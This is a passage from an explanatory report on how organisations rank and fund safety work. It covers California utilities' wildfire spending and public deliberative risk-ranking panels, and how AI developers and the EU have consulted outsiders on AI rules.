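A project's benefit-cost ratio also depends on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. Suppose a $15 million project prevents $1 million of harm a year for 40 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are worth $23.1 million today and the ratio is 1.5. At 7 per cent, they are worth $13.3 million and the ratio is 0.9. Borden and Lane covered discounting, among other subjects, in testimony for The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer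 group. They recalculated the scores of SDG&E and its sister company, Southern California Gas, and published the results beside the utilities' own scores.

Managers can also hide a weak job by grouping it with a strong one. Suppose one $10 million job would avert $40 million of harm and another would avert $5 million for the same price. Their benefit-cost ratios are 4 and 0.5, but if the utility files them as one programme, it reports only the combined ratio of 2.25. Federal managers similarly hid optional work in essential packages. Even when managers score each job separately and honestly, the scores can mislead if measures overlap, as Cox argued about priority lists in general. For example, trimming trees beside a power line does little to prevent fires once the utility has buried the line.

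Burying a power line costs $4 million a mile and insulated overhead wire costs a fifth as much, according to TURN in KTVU's *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*. For $100 million, PG&E could bury 25 miles or insulate 125. Insulation therefore prevents more harm for the money if each mile of it removes more than a fifth of the risk that burial would. However, it leaves more danger on each treated mile, which may matter in a town with one road out. Under rules adopted in December 2025, projects in the state's special undergrounding programme need a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1, the trade site Energy Central reported. A plan to bury a line could meet that requirement with a ratio of 2 even if insulating the same line would have a ratio of 6.

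### Hearings and consumer advocates

Since 2018 utilities have had to present their main risks in public and seek comments, according to Daily Energy Insider's *California Public Utilities Commission adopts new utility safety rules*. Customers can also speak at the commission's meetings. Dozens did so on 19 November 2026 to oppose higher bills, and the commission approved two increases for PG&E the same day.

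Specialists who can check the calculations have more influence. The commission's Public Advocates Office, known as Cal Advocates, represents customers. Independent groups such as TURN can also take part in rate cases, and if they contribute substantially to a decision, the commission can order the utility to pay their costs. The utility recovers these payments from its customers, who also pay for the utility's side of the case.

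In PG&E's 2023 rate case, the commission followed the advocates' advice and based its cost estimate for some routine overhead line repairs on data from 2016 to 2018. The estimate was $917 per repair. PG&E had wanted to use newer data, and the actual cost in 2024 was $2,410. An overspend can therefore result from a low estimate as well as from extra safety work. The gap doesn't prove the advocates were wrong, though, since a company that expects customers to cover its costs may control them poorly.

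Ava Community Energy, a public agency that buys electricity for local customers, said in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) that Cal Advocates might benefit from more resources to examine and contest utilities' spending. It also found that the commission does not regularly check whether utilities spent money as authorised, despite existing legal requirements. Ava warned that without such audits, customers may pay for the same work more than once.

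### The Camp Fire and PG&E's bankruptcy

In November 2018, equipment failed on a century-old PG&E transmission tower and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The commission had required risk filings for almost four years, but it did not adopt the uniform scoring rules until December 2018. The fire is therefore evidence against the system only as it stood before those rules.

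Claims from this and other fires pushed PG&E into bankruptcy in January 2019. T&D World's *‘We are at a turning point’* reports that PG&E had more than $71 billion in assets and was the largest utility to have filed at the time. Its shortage of money followed the disasters and did not cause them. A company that saves a few million dollars on old towers may later owe billions, but this risk did too little to deter PG&E, perhaps because its managers thought a fire was unlikely in any one year.

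The threat of liability is also limited, because the commission can let a utility that acted prudently pass the cost of a fire on to customers. A proposed decision in late 2026 rejected consumer advocates' claims of negligence and would spare PG&E most of the costs of two later fires, Kincade and Dixie. A 2019 law caps Edison's share of the damage from the 2025 Eaton fire at $4.3 billion, although estimates of the total damage run to tens of billions.

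### What the yearly reports revealed

A utility has to explain a gap between planned and actual operating costs if it exceeds $10 million, or if it exceeds both 20 per cent and $5 million. The dollar thresholds for capital projects are twice as high. A manager could cut a $4 million programme to $1 million without reaching either operating threshold. To catch such cases, the commission also requires an explanation when the amount of work, such as the number of poles replaced, differs from the plan by 20 per cent or more. Utilities don't count all their work in units, so this rule can still miss some cuts.

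Edison's reports contained clear warnings before the Eaton fire, which killed 19 people in January 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, the company left unspent $270 million meant for fixing transmission lines that hung too close to the ground, $155 million for capital maintenance and $38.5 million for operating maintenance. It carried out about half of its planned detailed inspections of transmission poles (27,941 of 57,440). Edison said it still met the state's inspection rules, had concentrated on areas with high fire risk, and could not control some of the delays.

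Cal Advocates warned in 2021 that Edison was failing to finish work it called "critical and necessary". It urged the commission to investigate and said customers might deserve a refund. The underspending continued for three more years.

Investigators traced the Eaton fire to a transmission line that Edison had not used since 1971. Petersen found no unspent item that would clearly have prevented the fire, and Edison said it had inspected the idle line every year. The company had told regulators that transmission lines were generally less likely to start fires than the smaller lines that serve homes, and it had spent heavily on the smaller lines instead. Its chief executive called the fire a "black swan event", an improbable disaster with severe consequences. One fire can't prove that Edison ranked the risks wrongly, but a score that multiplies likelihood by consequences will rank rare fires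 too low against frequent ones if analysts underestimate how bad the rare ones could be.

PG&E spent $15.8 billion in 2024, 15 per cent more than the commission had approved, but it spent much less than planned on some safety programmes. The CPUC staff review, *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), examines these programmes. The table compares two of PG&E's programmes with Edison's capital spending in 2025.

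| Safety, reliability and maintenance work | Approved | Spent | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E, worn overhead wires, 2024 | $46.9 million | $4.9 million | More urgent work elsewhere |
| PG&E, emergency preparedness, 2024 | $196.5 million | $41.1 million | Many costs moved to new accounts |
| Edison, distribution projects, 2025 | $3,850 million | $3,327 million | Storms, a late rate decision, slow expansion of work |
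| Edison, transmission projects, 2025 | $923 million | $596 million | Permits, redesign, contractor delays |

A large gap may not mean a large cut. In the emergency programme, for example, PG&E had recorded much of the spending under other codes. The gap in wire replacement is harder to excuse. Cal Advocates said PG&E had failed to complete this programme for five years in a row, underspending by $101 million. An independent safety monitor found that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles of wire its own standards required each year.

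At the same time, PG&E spent about $220 million more than planned on emergency replacements, some of them for failed wires. Cal Advocates argued that neglecting planned work had led to costly repairs, much as deferred maintenance did at Texas City. The emergency programme also covers other equipment, so neglected wires can't account for the whole $220 million.

PG&E first told the commission's staff that it had moved the money to fire-proofing its lines. It later said it had moved the money mainly because of other work, including emergency repairs, new poles and extra capacity. It did not say how much each type of work had received, and it refused to estimate when it would finish replacing the wires. PG&E pointed out that in 2022 the commission had rejected a proposal to make utilities file action plans for overdue work. The staff replied that they had asked only for a timeline, and recommended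 that PG&E provide one. They imposed no penalty or deadline in the review.

Flexibility can also help safety. The commission refused further money for devices that stop dangerously high pressure in gas pipes because it found the benefits did not justify the cost. PG&E considered such pressure one of its greatest safety risks and spent $22 million on the devices anyway.

In its report for 2025, Edison partly blames the regulator for that year's shortfall. Its rate case covered spending from January 2025, but the commission did not issue its decision until September. Edison says it held back spending until it knew how much it could collect from customers, and that storms early in the year took crews away from planned work. By the end of 2025, it had spent 20 per cent less than approved on capital projects to prevent wildfires and 64 per cent less on projects to prevent failures of underground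 equipment. It describes these gaps mainly as delays and expects to do the work later.

### Who pays for safety

Consumer advocates complain that utilities use safety to justify higher bills and then spend the money as they like. California's residential electricity rates rose from the seventh-highest in the United States in 2019 to the second-highest by 2026, and almost one household in five has an overdue electricity bill. In November 2026 the commission let PG&E begin charging customers $2.2 billion, including $456 million in costs the commission had not yet reviewed. PG&E will have to refund any part that the commission later finds unreasonable. The company says overall rates will stay about the same because other charges are ending.

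Edison replies that a fixed plan would soon be out of date. It prepared its 2025 forecast in 2022, and by the time the commission approved the money, its crews had found fewer dead trees than expected and faced more storm damage. Spending the approved sum on healthy trees would waste customers' money. The argument is sound, but it justifies moving money only when the new use is more valuable. Outsiders can't check whether this was true of the money PG&E moved away from worn wires, because the company named the new uses but not the amount spent on each.

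The advocates are also right that customers could pay twice. Suppose customers pay $10 million for 100 miles of new wire, but the utility replaces only 50 miles and spends the other $5 million on emergencies. If it asks for and gets another $5 million in the next rate case for the remaining 50 miles, customers will have paid $15 million, though they will also have received the emergency work. Whether that is fair depends on how urgent the emergencies were and whether the utility caused them by neglect. Consumer Watchdog, another advocacy group, has supported a bill to require audits of wildfire spending before further increases. All three large electric utilities opposed it, and SDG&E's lobbyist said the audits would duplicate the commission's reviews.

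### PG&E's cuts for 2027

In September 2026, PG&E cut its 2027 capital plan from $13.4 billion to $11.4 billion after legislators failed to pass a law limiting what utilities owe for wildfires. The company attributed the cut to high borrowing costs. It promised to maintain its wildfire safety plans in full and said it might delay connections for new homes and data centres instead.

This is a priority ranking of a sort, which funds fire prevention and leaves new customer connections unfunded. It may well be the safest choice, but it also puts pressure on legislators, because builders will notice a missing connection sooner than residents will notice a skipped inspection. PG&E's promise leaves room for cuts to safety work outside its wildfire plans, such as replacing worn wires in areas with a lower fire risk. Outsiders can compare the promise with the company's actual spending when it reports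 its 2027 results, due in spring 2028.

The commission is revising the rules in the meantime. In April 2026 it opened a new proceeding to set a standard for how much risk is tolerable, give its safety staff more time to review filings and update the benefit-cost method, according to Energy Central's *New Rulemakings at the CPUC*. It also plans to revise the rate case process, last updated comprehensively in 2007. DiGangi's *California PUC to revise general rate case plan around transparency goals* (2026) reports that Commissioner Darcie Houck suggested examining how utilities' pay relates to their performance. Two commissioners' terms end in January 2027, when Xavier Becerra becomes governor. He has promised to freeze electricity rates, which would leave utilities with less money for safety work unless they cut other spending.

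## Public panels that rank risks or advise AI developers

Customers spoke against PG&E's bills in November 2026, but nobody asked them which safety work the company should fund first. That question is hard to put to the public because people need to know something about each risk before they can compare them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for asking it, which grew out of a dispute at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 1980s over whose ranking of risks should count.

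### The staff's ranking and the public's

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 EPA managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems for a study called *Unfinished Business*. They considered cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as damage to materials. EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) compared their conclusions with Roper Organization opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 that asked about 15 problems.

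| Problem | EPA staff | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and hazardous waste | Medium to low | High (1st of 15) |
| Accidents at chemical plants | Medium to low | High (3rd) |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | Medium (7th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low (15th) |

EPA's priorities were closer to the polls than to its own staff's ranking. The staff accepted that hazardous waste was dangerous in some places, but few people lived near enough to a site to be harmed. The public seemed to know this, since only 16 per cent in the Roper polls thought any toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health, even though 76 per cent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem.

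Frederick Allen, a member of the EPA task force, thought the public lacked some of the information his colleagues had. He also recognised that the two groups had answered different questions. The staff had deliberately ignored whether people choose a risk, can control it or are used to it. Someone who minds a leaking waste dump more than the fumes from his own stove may have the facts right but object more to a danger that a company imposed on him.

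In EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers argued for following the experts. They said that money spent on small problems leaves people exposed to larger ones, and urged EPA to use whatever freedom it had in its budget to address the most serious risks. Opponents made their case at a conference in November 1992. The papers, collected in Resources for the Future's *Worst things first?*, include the charge that ranking by risk replaces public participation with "expert elitism". Some critics also doubted that anyone could put cancers and whales on the same scale.

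Such a list is also hard to use for deciding what to cut, because the EPA staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. They acknowledged that some problems might rank low only because the agency was already working on them. Suppose one problem causes 10 deaths a year while EPA spends $100 million on it, and would cause 500 if the spending stopped. Another causes 50 deaths a year, and EPA spends nothing on it. The second problem ranks higher, but moving the whole $100 million to it would cause 490 more deaths a year and prevent at most 50. To decide what to cut, an organisation has to estimate what would happen without each programme.

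EPA could not fully adopt either ranking. GAO found that the dozen or so environmental laws, each with its own standards, left the agency little room to set priorities by risk. Lee Thomas, who ran EPA in 1987, expected risk comparisons to influence the agency's budget more in future, but said they could not be the only factor.

It makes sense for experts to estimate how many people a hazard harms and for the public to judge how much each kind of harm matters. This split would probably have moved indoor air pollution up the public's list, since many people did not know how dangerous it was. It might have left hazardous waste near the top.

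### How the Carnegie Mellon method works

Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) tried to put this division into practice in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. They complained that earlier exercises had defined risks inconsistently and given people materials that made the risks hard to compare, and that nobody had tested whether the rankings were valid or reproducible. As a test case, they invented a middle school with 22 risks to its pupils.

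Experts first decide which hazards to compare and which features of each to describe, such as deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst event, and how much control people have over their exposure. They then write a summary sheet for each hazard, using the same format for all of them. In a later application to homeland security, each sheet was four pages long. The first page had a table of 17 features, and the rest covered how the hazard causes harm, who is exposed, and what the authorities already do about it.

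The participants read the sheets and rank the hazards alone. They then say how much each feature matters to them, and the organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking. Suppose a participant counts deaths three times as heavily as illness. Hazard P scores 2 for deaths and 8 for illness, so its total is 3 × 2 + 8 = 14. Hazard Q scores 4 and 1, so its total is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the calculation puts P first. If she had put Q first, she can keep her original order, but she has to consider whether she overlooked the illnesses or cares even more about deaths than she said.

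The participants then meet as a group, discuss their reasons and agree on a joint ranking. At the end, each of them ranks the hazards alone once more and may differ from the group's ranking. The homeland security workshops took five to six hours.

### How well people agreed

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, using the imaginary school. *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) reported three sessions with 23 laypeople, who ranked ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) repeated the exercise in China with five groups of eight or nine people. In autumn 2012, 26 Americans in three groups ranked ten homeland security hazards.

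The table gives the average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means they put the hazards in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Participants | Hazards | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 risk managers | School health and safety | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 23 American laypeople | Environmental | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Five groups in China | Environmental | 0.29 | 0.70 |
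| 26 American laypeople | Homeland security | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Agreement rose in every study, though in one of the three homeland security groups the rise was small enough to be due to chance. Morgan and colleagues also found that different groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which features of a risk mattered most. This is encouraging for budgeting, because people can accept the same order of cuts for different reasons. However, agreement was weaker for one set of risks that the researchers classed as high-variance, so the results depend partly on which risks people are asked to rank.

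Participants liked the process. On a scale from 0 to 6, the risk managers and the homeland security panelists both rated their satisfaction with their group's ranking at an average of 4.8. The homeland security panelists also approved of the government using the results (4.5).

It is less clear whether people converged because they learned from one another or because they deferred to the most confident person in the room. In all four studies, participants' final individual rankings were much closer to the group's ranking than to their own first attempts. Participants in the homeland security groups said the discussion had welcomed different opinions, but people who defer to others do not always notice it.

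Some evidence suggests that participants learned. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared rankings made with the method to a nationally representative survey, and found that the rankings made through deliberation were better informed and less biased. Some of the difference may come from who took part, since people willing to spend most of a day on risk tables are probably unusual.

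The homeland security panels found nuclear terrorism the hardest hazard to rank. One group ranked it first out of ten, another third and another sixth. It has never happened, and the estimates on its summary sheet covered a wider range than those for any other hazard. Some participants thought it very unlikely, and others thought it bound to happen eventually. The gravest risks that AI developers describe are similarly unprecedented and uncertain, so panels are likely to disagree about them even after a full day's work.

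A ranking of hazards also does not settle which measures to fund. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security, considering the method for one of their own exercises, pointed out that a ranking does not show how much worse one risk is than the next. Hazards that cause 1,000, 990 and 5 deaths a year get the same ranks as hazards that cause 1,000, 10 and 5. A serious hazard may also be impossible to reduce with any affordable measure. Someone still has to estimate what each measure costs and achieves.

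### What AI developers have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, consulted the public in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic uses "constitution" to mean a written set of principles for training its Claude models. The organisers chose about 1,000 American adults to reflect the population's age, sex, income and geography. Participants used an online tool called Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 35 each.

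The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements and turned the popular ones into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution for the Claude models it sold, but in 2024 it added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights.

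In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it published the results of its own project, called collective alignment. Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their preferences. OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that participants mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and put off or rejected other changes.

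In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants received briefing materials and talked in small groups, which is closer to the Carnegie Mellon method than online voting is. Anthropic later had Claude interview roughly 81,000 of its users about their hopes and fears for AI. The sample was very large, but it included only customers who had volunteered.

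None of these exercises appears to have asked participants how much a developer should spend on safety, what it should cut first or whether it should release a model. They dealt mainly with how models should behave or what people want from AI. OpenAI came closest to asking about money in 2025, when a commission it had set up heard advice from more than 500 nonprofit and community representatives on the company's charitable giving. The result was a $50 million fund for community organisations. OpenAI is not known to have consulted the public before holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, nor is Anthropic before delaying its next model.

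It is easier to consult the public on a model's behaviour than on a company's safety work. Anyone can read two chatbot answers and say which they prefer within a minute, but comparing a monitoring team with better protection against theft requires a summary sheet for each. The company would also have to reveal roughly what its safety work costs. It gives up little by changing a line in its model's instructions, but would find it embarrassing to ignore a public ranking of its safety work.

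The panels themselves are affordable. At the $100 each homeland security participant received, paying a hundred people would cost $10,000. Preparing the sheets takes more effort, since the researchers on that project went through over 400 technical publications to describe ten hazards.

### Who drafted the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a duty to provide appropriate resources for managing risk, was drafted through a much larger consultation. The European Commission's AI Office began the process in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants registered, including AI developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups, wrote successive drafts and invited comments on each.

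Most of these participants represented organisations with a stake in the outcome, and the group was not selected to resemble the European public. They commented on a text that others were writing, but did not vote on it or rank anything.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the largest developers had been given privileged access. Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The two groups believed this had weakened the code. At about the same time, some members of the European Parliament objected to the third draft, which had moved several risks, including large-scale discrimination, from the list developers had to assess to a list they could choose to consider.

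The unequal access is well established, but its effect is harder to prove. The chairs had good reason to ask developers what was feasible, since developers would have to follow the code. Meta refused to sign it, which suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted. But developers also had leverage outside the workshops, because signing was voluntary and the drafters had to worry about whether each large company would accept the text. Civil society groups that disliked the text had no comparable leverage.

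### How an organiser can steer the answer

A panel can rank only what is on its list. The organisers of the homeland security workshops chose ten hazards from catalogues of up to 300, because more than about 14 hazards tend to confuse people. The organisers had no stake in the result, but a developer that chose ten safety programmes for a panel could leave out the one it planned to close. One safeguard is to let the public help draw up the list. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* cites advice on the former nuclear weapons sites that the public should help plan a risk assessment and define its scope.

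The form of the question matters as much. *Engaging with comparative risk appraisals* surveyed 2,065 people about 12 environmental risks. Their judgements differed from those of an expert panel when they considered each risk separately, but their ranking was similar to the experts' when they compared all 12 together. An organiser could therefore make the public seem alarmist by asking about one risk at a time, or get support for the experts by presenting all the risks at once. In this case, presenting them together is also the better way to ask when setting a budget.

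Even an accurate summary can favour one hazard over another. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year and another kills 10,000 about once a century. Both kill 100 people a year on average, so they look equal on a sheet that gives only the average. If the sheet gives only the worst case, the second looks a hundred times as bad. The homeland security sheets gave both the average and the worst case.

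The choice of participants can decide the result in a small panel. Three groups with identical sheets gave nuclear terrorism three different ranks, so an organiser who held several sessions and published only one could choose the result. In Oregon, most of the people at the meetings on medical priorities were health workers. Anthropic's 2023 sample was more balanced but entirely American, although Claude has users all over the world.

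Finally, the organiser can ignore the panel's advice. The Department of Energy can reject what its site advisory boards recommend, and AI developers have promised only to listen, so they can adopt the suggestions that suit them and quietly drop the rest. A developer could make this harder by promising, before it knows the result, to publish the panel's full ranking and explain each departure from it by a fixed date. The ranking would still not be binding, but outsiders could see what the company had ignored.

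### Keeping secrets from a panel

AI developers can reasonably object to opening their safety budgets to the public. A detailed account of how a company detects attempts to make a biological weapon would help people evade detection. Publishing the order in which the company would cut its protections could be worse, because someone who wanted to steal a model's weights would learn which protection would go first and could wait until the company ran short of money.

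A panel can rank aims without seeing the defences. Its members could decide whether preventing the theft of a model matters more than preventing its misuse by customers without knowing the details of the developer's security. The homeland security panels ranked nuclear terrorism, anthrax attacks and cyberattacks using sheets that contained no classified or sensitive information, and most members were satisfied with the result.

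But someone with access to the secrets must then turn the aims into a list of measures, and the public cannot watch them do it. Suppose that a panel gives preventing theft a weight of 6 and preventing misuse a weight of 4. The company has two measures at the same price, one that would prevent 2 units of harm from theft and one that would prevent 5 units of harm from misuse. Multiplying harm prevented by weight gives scores of 12 and 20, so the company should fund the misuse measure first, although the panel cared more about theft. If a manager who prefers the theft measure claims that it would prevent 4 units, its score rises to 24 and it ranks first. The panel could not detect this, and its members might even think the false ranking matched their priorities better than the true one, because it puts theft first.

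An auditor with the necessary clearance could check the estimates in private and publish only whether the company's list followed from the panel's weights. The auditor would also have to see the list again after a budget cut, when managers have the strongest reason to revise their estimates.
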